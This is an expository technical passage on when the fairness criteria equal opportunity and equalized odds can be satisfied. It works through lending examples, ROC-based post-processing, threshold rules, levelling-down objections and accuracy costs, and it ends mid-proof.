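# When Equal Opportunity and Equalized Odds Can Be Satisfied: Base Rates, Error Rates and Tolerances

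## Base rates, error rates and the meaning of feasibility

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are fairness criteria for classifiers, which are rules that turn what an institution knows about a person into a yes or a no. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, courts to judge who is likely to reoffend, and employers to choose whom to interview. Both criteria require a classifier to make certain errors equally often in different groups, such as men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed them in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

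Whether a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds depends on the population. Groups often differ in how common the good outcome is and in how well the available information predicts it, and both differences make the criteria harder to meet. The answer also depends on what "can" means, because people use "feasible" in at least four senses.

### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups. Every applicant has features X (income, credit history and so on), a group A, and a true outcome Y, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. The lender's decision Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The counts below are invented, and they include whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

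| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 510 | 180 |
| Would repay, refused | 90 | 120 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 70 |
| Would default, refused | 320 | 630 |
| Base rate | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 510/600 = 85% | 180/300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 80/400 = 20% | 70/700 = 10% |
| Overall error | 170/1,000 = 17% | 190/1,000 = 19% |

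The base rate of group a, written π_a, is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive, which in this example means repayment. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier marks positive, here the share of repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the classifier marks positive, here the share of defaulters who get one. Many lending models instead predict default and label it as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, mentions that this often causes confusion.

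The lender turns away 15% of the creditworthy applicants in group 1 and 40% of those in group 2, although its overall errors for the two groups are close, at 17% and 19%. An auditor who looked only at the overall errors might conclude that the lender treats the groups about alike.

### What the criteria require

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2).

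Equalized odds requires this and also the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2).

Put another way, equalized odds requires that the decision carry no further information about the group once the true outcome is known. The lender in the table fails both criteria, with a gap of 25 points in the true positive rate and 10 points in the false positive rate. Equal opportunity is the weaker criterion because it applies only to people who would repay.

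Both criteria condition on the true outcome, Y. Hardt and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to the simpler requirement of equal approval rates. Equal approval rates would rule out even a perfect lender, who in this example would approve 60% of one group and 30% of the other. They would also allow a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Conditioning on Y avoids both problems because it compares people who, on this view, have the same claim to a loan. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a lending example in which women repay more often than men. The lender may then refuse men more often overall, but it may not refuse creditworthy men more often than creditworthy women.

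The analysis above assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Tang and Zhang (2022) make this assumption explicit in *Attainability and Optimality*, where they treat the recorded data as unbiased and examine only the prediction. If past discrimination has shaped the recorded outcomes, equal error rates measured against them are much weaker evidence of fairness.

Predictive parity conditions on the lender's decision rather than on repayment. It requires the share of approved applicants who would repay to be the same in both groups. Here that share is 86% in group 1 and 72% in group 2, so predictive parity does not hold. Equalized odds does not imply predictive parity.

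### Scores, thresholds and unavoidable error

Most classifiers start from a score that is higher when a positive outcome seems more likely, and approve everyone above a threshold. If the lender sets the threshold at the top of the scale, it approves nobody, and the true and false positive rates are both zero. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, until the lender approves everybody and both are one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the set of pairs of false and true positive rates produced by varying the threshold. A score that carries no information gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a better score gives a curve further above it.

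Each group has its own curve. *Classification* plots these curves for Federal Reserve credit data on 174,047 people. The area under the curve is noticeably larger for White borrowers than for Black borrowers, so the score separates good from bad risks better for White borrowers. A lender with a group-aware classifier, which may use group membership in its decisions (a group-blind one may not), can set a different threshold for each group without retraining the model. This is the usual form of post-processing. The lender can also decide some cases by a weighted coin flip. A group's reachable region is the set of all pairs of rates that a score or classifier can produce in that group, including with coin flips. Hardt and colleagues built their method on the overlap of these regions.

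No score predicts repayment better than the probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, P(Y = 1 | X, A). This score is calibrated, so in each group, 70% of people with score 0.7 repay. If the two kinds of error count equally, the Bayes-optimal classifier approves everyone whose probability exceeds one half, and no rule using the same features has a lower error rate. For a person with repayment probability p, the optimal decision is still wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The average of this error probability over a group is the group's unavoidable error rate.

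The unavoidable error is separate from the base rate. Suppose half the people in one group have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 10% chance, while in another group the chances are 70% and 30%. Both base rates are 50%, but the unavoidable error is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe two ways such a difference arises. The features may predict less in one group, as a credit file does for people who have borrowed little. Or the features may mean the same thing in both groups, but more members of one group have feature values for which the outcome is hard to predict. In both cases, reducing the error requires new variables, not more training data of the same kind. Chen and colleagues also point out that the unavoidable error is hard to estimate when there are many features, and *Arbitrariness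 and Social Prediction* (2023) adds that the Bayes-optimal classifier is typically unavailable in practice. So a theorem that takes the unavoidable error as its input can explain why a conflict arises, but a particular lender may not be able to use it to calculate how large the conflict is.

The optimal classifier generally violates both criteria when base rates differ. Scores tend to be lower in a group with a lower base rate, so a threshold of one half rejects a larger share of the people who would repay, as in the table above. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an extreme case in which every member of one group has a probability somewhat below one half and every member of the other somewhat above. The optimal classifier then approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. These violations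 arise because the features don't fully determine the outcome. If they did, the optimal classifier would be perfect and would satisfy both criteria whatever the base rates. When they don't, it satisfies the criteria only in rather special populations. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) calls a distribution "ideal" for equal opportunity if the optimal scores of the two groups follow the same distribution within each true outcome, so that the optimal classifier complies at any threshold.

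Critics take this as an argument against the criteria, since enforcing equal error rates can make a classifier worse for some group than it needs to be. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates show who is harmed by mistakes, and that reporting them gives institutions a reason to collect better data. This seems to support measuring the gap more than forcing it to zero.

### Equal rates, unequal overall error

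A group's overall error is a weighted average of its two error rates, and the base rate supplies the weights:

error_a = π_a(1 − TPR_a) + (1 − π_a)FPR_a.

For group 1 in the table this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17, as it should be. Now suppose the lender finds a rule that satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups. The error is 24% in group 1 and 19.5% in group 2. Nothing has gone wrong with the rule. Group 1 contains more repayers, and repayers are the people about whom this rule errs more often. Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the general relation:

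error_1 − error_2 = (π_1 − π_2)(1 − TPR − FPR).

When base rates differ, the accuracy gap closes only if 1 − TPR equals FPR, meaning the classifier rejects good applicants at the same rate as it approves bad ones. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) presents a theorem that equal error rates and equal accuracy are compatible only when base rates are equal, which is generally right but omits this exception. In the paper's worked case, the group with the lower base rate has the lower accuracy, 0.71, because the false positive rate has a larger effect on that group's accuracy. The accuracy gap can never exceed the difference in base rates times the sum of the two error rates, so Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train models to keep that sum small while aligning the groups.

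Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This is true among repayers and among defaulters, but overall accuracy can still differ between groups.

The equalized-odds rule also leaves approval rates unequal, at 48% for group 1 and 31.5% for group 2. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, such a rule can equalize approval rates only if TPR = FPR, meaning that approval is independent of repayment within each group.

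### Four meanings of "feasible"

In the weakest sense, a criterion is feasible if at least one classifier satisfies it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are always feasible in this sense, whatever the data. A lender that approves everybody has true and false positive rates of 100% in each group, and a lender that decides every application by tossing the same coin also has equal rates across groups. Stating only that equalized odds "can be satisfied" is therefore almost uninformative.

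It is more useful to require that the compliant classifier also be informative, meaning that its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. Tang and Zhang examine mathematically whether the violation can be exactly zero with unlimited data. They find that deterministic classifiers can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on how features, groups and outcomes relate. If decisions can be randomised, an informative classifier can satisfy equalized odds under mild assumptions.

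An informative classifier may still not be useful. Trivial accuracy is the accuracy of giving everyone the more common answer. In the lending example it is 55%, since 1,100 of the 2,000 applicants would default. A rule with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 50% in both groups is informative and satisfies equalized odds, but its accuracy is 54.5%, so the lender would make fewer mistakes by rejecting every applicant. When positives are the minority, an equalized-odds classifier is more accurate than the constant answer only if TPR/FPR exceeds (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate of the whole population.

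For some populations, no classifier meets this standard, even under equal opportunity alone. Pinzón and colleagues construct an example with two groups of equal size. In a lending version of their example, three quarters of the first group have a 45% chance of repaying and the rest have a 75% chance, while half of the second group have a 75% chance and half have an 80% chance. Approving everyone is correct 65% of the time. The most accurate classifier without the constraint refuses only the 45% applicants and is correct 68.75% of the time, but it approves every repayer in the second group and only about 36% of those in the first. To keep the true positive rates equal, a lender must refuse about nine applicants in the second group for every ten it refuses among the 45% applicants. On average, those ten refusals add one correct decision and the nine remove more than four, so approving everyone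 is the most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity.

Pinzón and colleagues also prove that the conflict cannot occur if each group contains some people above one half and some below. Their example fails this condition because nobody in the second group is below. A proof cannot show how often real populations resemble this example, but experiments on real data provide more direct evidence. For instance, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports training 11,000 models on six datasets and measuring how accurate a classifier can be at each level of disparity. Records of deployed systems provide evidence about whether institutions achieve anything similar outside the laboratory.

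Finally, someone has to find the classifier and confirm that it complies using a limited number of cases, which puts exact equality statistically out of reach. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which a sample holds two repayers from one group and three from the other. The true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the two rates can match only at 0 or 1. Larger samples reduce the problem, but equal rates in a sample almost never mean exactly equal rates in the population, so practical versions of the criteria allow a small gap, or tolerance. Small counts also occur in larger datasets. In *Group Fairness Metrics*, a teaching text built on synthetic hiring data, splitting a test set of 1,200 applicants by gender and test score leaves one subgroup with 22 people. An error rate for that subgroup would rest on even fewer, since it counts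 only those who share the same true outcome.

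## The error rates each group can reach

Suppose for now that a lender knows its true and false positive rates in each group exactly, with no sampling error. Whether it can satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds then depends on which rates it can reach in each group. Hardt and colleagues plot each group as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and work out where the lender can move that point without retraining its model.

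### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

In the simplest case, the lender has a finished classifier that outputs only yes or no. The lender's new rule may use that output, the applicant's group and a random draw, but none of the applicant's other features. Hardt and colleagues call such a rule a derived predictor.

The rule has two settings in each group. Let p_a be the probability that the lender keeps a yes in group a, and q_a the probability that it turns a no into a yes. The new rates, marked with a prime, are

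FPR′_a = p_a FPR_a + q_a(1 − FPR_a)

TPR′_a = p_a TPR_a + q_a(1 − TPR_a).

If both settings are 0, the lender refuses everyone and the group sits at (0, 0). If both are 1, it approves everyone and the group sits at (1, 1). With p_a = 1 and q_a = 0, the lender keeps every decision and the group stays at (FPR_a, TPR_a). With p_a = 0 and q_a = 1, the lender reverses every decision and the group moves to (1 − FPR_a, 1 − TPR_a). Coin flips average these four points, so the group can reach any point in their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This region is a parallelogram with (0, 0) and (1, 1) at opposite corners, and it widens as the classifier improves.

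Equalized odds requires all groups to share one point that lies in every group's parallelogram, while equal opportunity requires only that their points have the same true positive rate.

All the parallelograms share the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where approval is unrelated to repayment. If the classifier carries some information in every group, each parallelogram also contains a triangle above the diagonal, with the whole diagonal as its base, and these triangles overlap. This overlap makes Tang and Zhang's informative equalized-odds classifier possible. If the classifier's true and false positive rates are equal in one group, that group's parallelogram shrinks to the diagonal, and the lender can then satisfy equalized odds only by making uninformative decisions in every other group too.

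### The linear programme

Usually many points qualify, and the lender wants the cheapest. Let w_a be group a's share of all applicants, and suppose the two kinds of error count equally. The lender's problem is to

minimise Σ_a w_a[π_a(1 − TPR′_a) + (1 − π_a)FPR′_a]

subject to TPR′_1 = TPR′_2, FPR′_1 = FPR′_2, and every p_a and q_a between 0 and 1.

All of this is linear in p_a and q_a, so it is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. With two groups, there are four unknowns. For equal opportunity, the lender drops the equation for the false positive rates. If one kind of error costs more than the other, the lender multiplies the term for each kind of error by its cost.

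Base rates appear only in the quantity to be minimised. They don't affect which points a group can reach, because each error rate describes only people with the same true outcome. So in this framework, a difference in base rates can mean that complying raises that quantity substantially, but it can't make compliance impossible. Under equalized odds, every group has the same error rates, so the only base rate that affects the quantity is that of the whole population.

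### A worked example

In a new example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 50% would repay, and in group B, 30% would. The classifier's false positive rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, and its true positive rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

Group B's parallelogram lies entirely inside group A's, so the points both groups can reach are those in group B's. A linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner, so only the four corners of group B's parallelogram need checking. Refusing everyone gives a total error of 40%, approving everyone gives 60%, and the mirror image of group B's point gives 72%. Group B's own point, (0.20, 0.60), gives the lowest total error, 28%.

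Group B's decisions therefore stay as they are. For group A the lender solves

0.10p + 0.90q = 0.20 and 0.80p + 0.20q = 0.60,

which gives p = 5/7 and q = 1/7. It keeps five sevenths of group A's approvals, chosen at random, and turns one seventh of the refusals into approvals.

| Rule | A: FPR, TPR | A: error | B: FPR, TPR | B: error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10%, 80% | 15% | 20%, 60% | 26% | 20.5% |
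| Best equalized-odds rule | 20%, 60% | 30% | 20%, 60% | 26% | 28% |
| Best equal-opportunity rule | 7.5%, 60% | 23.75% | 20%, 60% | 26% | 24.9% |
| Equal opportunity by raising B | 10%, 80% | 15% | 60%, 80% | 48% | 31.5% |

Equalized odds doubles group A's error rate. The lender refuses 100 more people in that group who would have repaid and approves 50 more who will default.

The best equal-opportunity rule costs the lender less because it allows the false positive rates to differ. The lender keeps three quarters of group A's approvals and doesn't change any refusals. It could instead raise group B's true positive rate to 80%, as in the last row. But it can't tell which of group B's refused applicants would repay, so it would have to approve half of them at random, and most of those would default.

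The coin flips also treat individuals differently by group. An applicant whom the original classifier approves has a 5/7 chance of a loan in group A and is certain of one in group B. An applicant it refuses has a 1/7 chance in group A and no chance in group B. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to this because members of one group cannot get the odds offered to the other. Some institutions may not randomise at all.

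### From decisions to scores

A yes-or-no prediction discards most of the model's information about a person. If the lender still has the score, each group has an ROC curve instead of a single point, and its reachable region is the convex hull of that curve. Hardt and colleagues exclude the area below the diagonal, where decisions are worse than random guessing.

The lender can reach a point under the curve by choosing at random between two thresholds. Suppose that in some group a threshold of 0.7 gives a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 50%, while a threshold of 0.4 gives 25% and 80%. A lender that tosses a fair coin to choose the threshold for each applicant ends up halfway between, at 15% and 65%. Applicants above 0.7 always get the loan, those below 0.4 never do, and the coin matters only for those in between. Two thresholds are enough for any point in the region,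 but no mix of thresholds reaches a point above it. *FROC* (2024) states that post-processing can't lift a ROC curve, so a lender needs a better score to reach those higher points.

For equalized odds, the lender needs a point on or under every group's curve. At each false positive rate, the highest such point is on the lowest curve, so the pointwise minimum of the groups' curves is in effect the ROC curve of the best equalized-odds classifier. If one group's curve is the lowest throughout, the lender uses an ordinary threshold for that group and coin flips for the others. If the curves cross, the minimum follows different groups' curves on either side of the crossing, so the combined classifier can be worse than the score is in any single group.

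Where the groups' ROC curves cross, each group needs only one threshold and no randomisation. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* treats the crossing nearest to (0, 1), the perfect classifier, as the best choice for two groups. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a lender that wants to minimise its costs should choose based on the overall base rate and the cost of each type of error. Hardt and colleagues warn that a crossing may be a poor trade-off.

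Jiang and Dobriban (2025) use the same geometry in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. They solve for the groups' rates directly, with the hulls as constraints, and then look for a mixture of thresholds that produces those rates while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. They use this method to impose several fairness criteria at once, each with a tolerance.

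### Why equal opportunity needs no coin flips

A continuous ROC curve passes through every true positive rate between 0 and 1, so each group has a threshold that produces whatever rate the lender chooses. The worked example needed a coin only because a yes-or-no classifier is effectively a score with two values, and its ROC curve jumps from one point to the next.

The lender then only has to choose the common true positive rate. The total cost is a convex function of that rate, so the lender can find the minimum by ternary search, repeatedly trying two values inside the range and discarding the part beyond the worse one. A single threshold is sure to be the cheapest way to reach a given true positive rate only if the ROC curve is concave, since otherwise randomizing between two thresholds can cost less. The curve is always concave when the score is the probability of repayment given everything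 the lender knows.

For this score the best rule has an explicit form. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives it, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses such rules on the assumption that the probabilities are continuously distributed. Under equal opportunity, the lender lowers the usual threshold of one half to

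1/(2 + t/(w_aπ_a))

in the group with the lower true positive rate and raises it to

1/(2 − t/(w_bπ_b))

in the group with the higher one, increasing t from zero until the two rates meet. The products w_aπ_a and w_bπ_b are the shares of all applicants who are repayers from each group, so the threshold moves further in the group that supplies fewer repayers. With the group sizes and base rates of the first lending example the shares are 30% for group 1 and 15% for group 2. Setting t = 0.05 then lowers group 2's threshold to about 43% and raises group 1's to about 55%.

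In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the threshold result to partial fairness and to a much wider set of fairness measures. They consider every possible decision rule and find that the best trade-offs between the decision-maker's utility and fairness always come from deterministic, group-specific thresholds on the probability of success. For some measures, the best rule approves people *below* a threshold, but earlier proofs had already shown that for equal true positive rates it approves people above one. Equalized odds may still require randomizing some decisions because it compares two rates across groups, whereas the measures in the paper compare one average benefit.

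### Matching curves

Equalized odds also requires no randomization when the groups' ROC curves coincide. Hardt and colleagues distinguish two cases. The curves are identical if every threshold gives the same point in each group, so any common threshold satisfies equalized odds. They are matching if they trace the same set of points but reach a given point at different thresholds, so the lender has to set group-specific thresholds.

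One constructed example has two groups of equal size, with base rates of about 88% and 12%. In both groups, a single feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people with a positive outcome and on −1 for everyone else. To account for the base rates, the best score adds 1 to the feature in the first group and subtracts 1 in the second. These shifts don't change either group's ROC curve, so the two groups have the same ROC curve.

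Without a constraint, the most accurate rule approves anyone with a score above zero. Its true positive rate is 98% in the first group and 50% in the second, and its false positive rates are 50% and 2%. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender undoes the shift and approves anyone whose *feature* is above zero, which gives a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% in both groups. So a gap of 76 points in the base rate does not prevent an informative, deterministic classifier from satisfying equalized odds, provided the feature has the same distribution in both groups given the outcome. But the error rate doubles from 8% to 16%, which is higher than the 12% from approving everyone in the first group and refusing everyone in the second.

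Whether the correction is fair depends on facts outside these statistics. In this example the unconstrained score uses group membership, which looks like profiling. Hardt and colleagues build a second example in which the score is a person's wealth, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and the groups differ in wealth. In that case the correction shifts people's scores according to their group. The joint distribution of outcome, group and scores is the same in both examples, so no test using only those variables can distinguish them.

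### Why the best score is enough

So far the lender has adjusted an existing model. Hardt and colleagues prove that training a new model with the constraint built in can't do better if the existing score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows. For any way of weighting errors, and any criterion that depends only on outcomes, groups and decisions, some rule that uses only this score and the group is at least as good as every rule that uses the full features (their Proposition 5.2). The best equalized-odds and equal-opportunity classifiers can therefore both be derived from the score (Corollary 5.3). If the score is not the true probability, a new model might do better, because the original features could contain useful information the score has lost.

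The proof converts any rule that uses the full features into one that uses only the group and the score, which is the probability of repayment. When an applicant arrives, the new rule picks at random another person with the same group and score, and gives the applicant the decision that the original rule would give that person. Among people with a 70% chance of repaying, the features carry no further information about who will repay, because the 70% already takes them all into account. The swap therefore leaves the error rates in each group exactly the same. Because the swap may involve chance, it also helps show why the optimal rule can need to randomize.

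Tang and Zhang prove that training with the constraint built in is always at least as good as post-processing and sometimes better. As they point out, this is compatible with the earlier result because their proof concerns post-processing of yes-or-no decisions. A lender that has kept only the decisions can't recover the differences between applicants on the same side of the threshold. Real scores contain more information than a yes or a no but only approximate the true probabilities, so the guarantee for true probabilities holds only approximately.

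### The levelling-down objection

In the worked example, equalized odds helps nobody. Group B's applicants get the same decisions they would have had without it, creditworthy people in group A lose loans, and the lender makes more mistakes. Philosophers call this levelling down, and use it as an objection to theories that value equality for its own sake, which imply that a change can be an improvement in one respect even if it is worse for some people and better for no one.

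In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) raise the objection to parity criteria in general. They imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first raise detection for Black patients until any further gain would reduce accuracy too much. They can still narrow the gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. More cancers then go untreated, and no Black patient is better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them.

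They argue that the problem arises because parity requires equal rates without specifying their level. Equal opportunity doesn't specify whether the shared true positive rate should be 60% or 90%, so developers choose the rate that gives the highest accuracy. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the classifier is least certain about it, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate compliant rule therefore tends to raise the lower group's rate part of the way and reduce the higher group's rate to match, as the threshold formula above does. Developers often miss this because reports usually give the gap between the groups but omit each group's rate.

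The objection is stronger against equalized odds than against equal opportunity. A lender that may use group membership already minimises each group's error separately, so neither criterion can reduce any group's overall error. They can, however, improve the treatment of creditworthy people in the worse-off group. Equal opportunity often does so, though the result depends heavily on group sizes. If group B in the worked example made up less than about 28% of the applicants, the best equal-opportunity rule would leave group A unchanged and raise group B's true positive rate to 80%. Equalized odds helps them much less. Group B can't rise above its own curve, so its repayers can gain only if the lender also approves more of its defaulters. Even if group B were only 5% of the applicants, the best equalized-odds rule would pull the other 95% down to group B's rates, and the total error would rise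 from 15.6% to 29.8%.

Recent work points to a similar conclusion about a different technique, adding a penalty for unfairness during training. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) finds, on three samples of an employment dataset, that simple penalties can produce models that could be improved for some group without doing worse for any other. These tests measure fairness between individuals, so they are only indirect evidence about equal error rates.

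Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates that every group must reach. Nothing is gained by lowering the rate for a group that is already above the minimum. In the worked example, a minimum true positive rate of 70% would leave group A at 80% and raise group B to 70%. Group B's false positive rate would rise to 40%, and the total error would be 26%, which is lower than under equalized odds. Creditworthy people in group B would benefit, but the two groups' true positive rates would still differ by ten points. Choosing the minimum also requires a judgement about harm that developers can avoid making under parity.

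### The reply from incentives

Hardt and colleagues accept that an equalized-odds classifier must be as inaccurate for everyone as it is for the group that is hardest to predict. They defend this requirement on the grounds that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from that group to the lender, who can improve the predictions. A lender that only maximises profit may find it unprofitable to predict well for a small group. Under equalized odds, that group's ROC curve limits the error rates the lender can reach for every group.

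In the worked example, suppose better data would bring group B to group A's point, with a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 80%. If the groups are equal in size, this reduces total error by 6.5 percentage points for an unconstrained lender, from 20.5% to 14%, and by 14 points for a lender under equalized odds. If group B is only 5% of the applicants, the reduction is 0.65 points for an unconstrained lender, 1.75 under equal opportunity and 14.9 under equalized odds. The incentive to get better data is strongest under equalized odds for the same reason that levelling down is worst there.

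Other theoretical work supports the mechanism. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, model a firm whose data about a disadvantaged group contain errors. Without a fairness constraint, those errors don't affect the firm's decisions about the other group, so it has little reason to correct them if the disadvantaged group is small. A constraint ties the two groups' thresholds together, so cleaner data about the disadvantaged group improve decisions about both. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) has a similar example with a different notion of fairness. A portal can identify the one good candidate in the majority group but can't tell which minority candidate is slightly better than that one. It gains almost nothing by finding out if it only maximises utility, but it gains a lot under the fairness requirement.

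These are models, and neither shows that a real firm responded to a parity requirement by collecting better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that levelling down could put useful pressure on a company, especially if the group made worse off is its largest customer base, but they doubt that it does so by itself. They think most levelling down is unintentional, and a developer who enforces parity with the data at hand may never ask whether better data exist.

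The reply also depends on whether prediction can be improved. Hardt and colleagues advise using their adjustment only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. At that point the incentive can no longer lead to better predictions, and people in the better-predicted group are made worse off without any benefit to the other group. The argument therefore applies much better to a group that lenders have neglected than to one whose repayment is hard to predict from any data they could obtain.

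## How base rates and unavoidable error set the cost in accuracy

A group's base rate affects how many extra mistakes a lender makes when it changes its error rates in that group to meet a fairness criterion, but it doesn't limit which error rates the lender can reach. The lender makes no extra mistakes if the most accurate classifier already meets the criterion.

### When the most accurate classifier already complies

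The optimal classifier always satisfies equal opportunity when the features fully determine the outcome, which Pinzón and colleagues call the deterministic case. They note that this compatibility with perfect accuracy was part of the original argument for equal opportunity.

Most real outcomes are probabilistic, so applicants with identical files sometimes repay and sometimes don't. The file may omit something important or contain errors. Pinzón and colleagues add the case of two identical candidates for a single job, where the employer has to refuse one of them. Approving each applicant at random, with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, doesn't restore equal opportunity or equalized odds. If everyone in one group has a 40% chance of repaying and everyone in the other has a 60% chance, the true positive rates would be 40% and 60%. Than (2026) proves more generally, in *No-Free-Fairness*,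 that if some cost in a subgroup is irreducible, every decision rule has to trade overall performance against disparity.

A simple model shows how base rates and unavoidable error combine. Suppose the optimal rule approves a share p_a of group a and is wrong about each member with the same probability η_a < 1/2. (In the linear programme above, p_a had a different meaning.) *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) uses this model with the same p and η in both groups, but here they may differ.

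The repayers in group a are the approved applicants for whom the rule is right and the refused applicants for whom it is wrong. The base rate is therefore

π_a = p_a(1 − η_a) + (1 − p_a)η_a.

The error rates follow by counting how many repayers and defaulters the rule approves:

TPR_a = p_a(1 − η_a) / [p_a(1 − η_a) + (1 − p_a)η_a]

FPR_a = p_aη_a / [p_aη_a + (1 − p_a)(1 − η_a)].

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by p_a(1 − η_a) shows that the true positive rate depends only on the ratio

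(1 − p_a)η_a / [p_a(1 − η_a)],

which is the number of refused repayers for each approved one. The optimal rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly when this ratio is the same in every group. In the same way, the false positive rate depends only on (1 − p_a)(1 − η_a)/(p_aη_a), the number of refused defaulters for each approved one. Equalized odds requires both ratios to agree across groups. Their product is ((1 − p_a)/p_a)², and dividing the first by the second gives (η_a/(1 − η_a))². So if η is above zero, the optimal rule satisfies equalized odds only when p and η are both the same in every group.

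| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2, if easier to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved, p | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Unavoidable error, η | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Base rate | 50% | 34% | 31.8% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4.5% | 2% |

With an unavoidable error η of 10% in both groups, the optimal rule approves 90% of the repayers in group 1 but only 79% of those in group 2. The rates differ because the rule refuses more of group 2, which has the lower base rate, and a tenth of the people it refuses would have repaid. For the true positive rates to match, η in group 2 would have to be 1/22, or about 4.5%, which is less than half of group 1's. Even then, the false positive rates would be 10% in group 1 and 2% in group 2, so the rule would still fail equalized odds.

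Equal base rates do not guarantee equal true positive rates either. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 50% and unavoidable errors of 10% and 30%, the true positive rates are 90% and 70%.

Compliance can also depend on where the lender sets its threshold. In the table's last column, approved applicants have a 95.5% chance of repaying in group 2 and a 90% chance in group 1. A lender that requires a 92% chance would approve nobody in group 1 and 30% of group 2. The "ideal" distributions defined in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* avoid this problem because they comply at every threshold, but they also require equal base rates unless the outcomes are deterministic. At any given score, the odds of repayment equal the group's overall odds times the score's frequency among repayers divided by its frequency among defaulters. If a score implies the same odds of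 repayment in both groups and these frequencies also match across groups, the overall odds, and therefore the base rates, must be equal.

### What compliance costs in this model

Suppose groups 1 and 2 are equal in size and each has an unavoidable error of 10%, as in the table's first two columns. The best rules are then as follows.

| Rule | TPR, groups 1 and 2 | FPR, groups 1 and 2 | Error, groups 1 and 2 | Total error |
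|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90%, 79% | 10%, 4.5% | 10%, 10% | 10% |
| Best equal-opportunity rule | 79%, 79% | 8.8%, 4.5% | 14.7%, 10% | 12.4% |
| Best equalized-odds rule | 80%, 80% | 8.9%, 8.9% | 14.3%, 12.6% | 13.4% |

Equalized odds increases the total number of mistakes by about a third, even though the groups have the same unavoidable error.

Under equal opportunity, the lender matches the rates by refusing some group 1 applicants it would otherwise approve. Raising group 2's rate instead would reduce accuracy much more, because the lender would have to approve ten refused applicants to reach one more who would repay. It would reduce accuracy less only if group 2 made up less than about 14% of all applicants.

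Under equalized odds, the best common point is where the two groups' ROC curves cross. To reach it, the lender randomly refuses about 11% of the group 1 applicants it would otherwise approve and randomly approves about 5% of the group 2 applicants it would otherwise refuse, which raises both groups' error rates.

### A lower bound on error under equal error rates

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a bound that holds for every population with two groups and unequal base rates. Let π be the base rate of the whole population and Δ the gap between the groups' approval rates. Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds has

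error ≥ min(π, 1 − π) × (1 − Δ/|π_1 − π_2|).

The proof has two steps. Group a's approval rate is FPR + π_a(TPR − FPR), and both error rates are the same in the two groups, so subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

Δ = |π_1 − π_2| × |TPR − FPR|.

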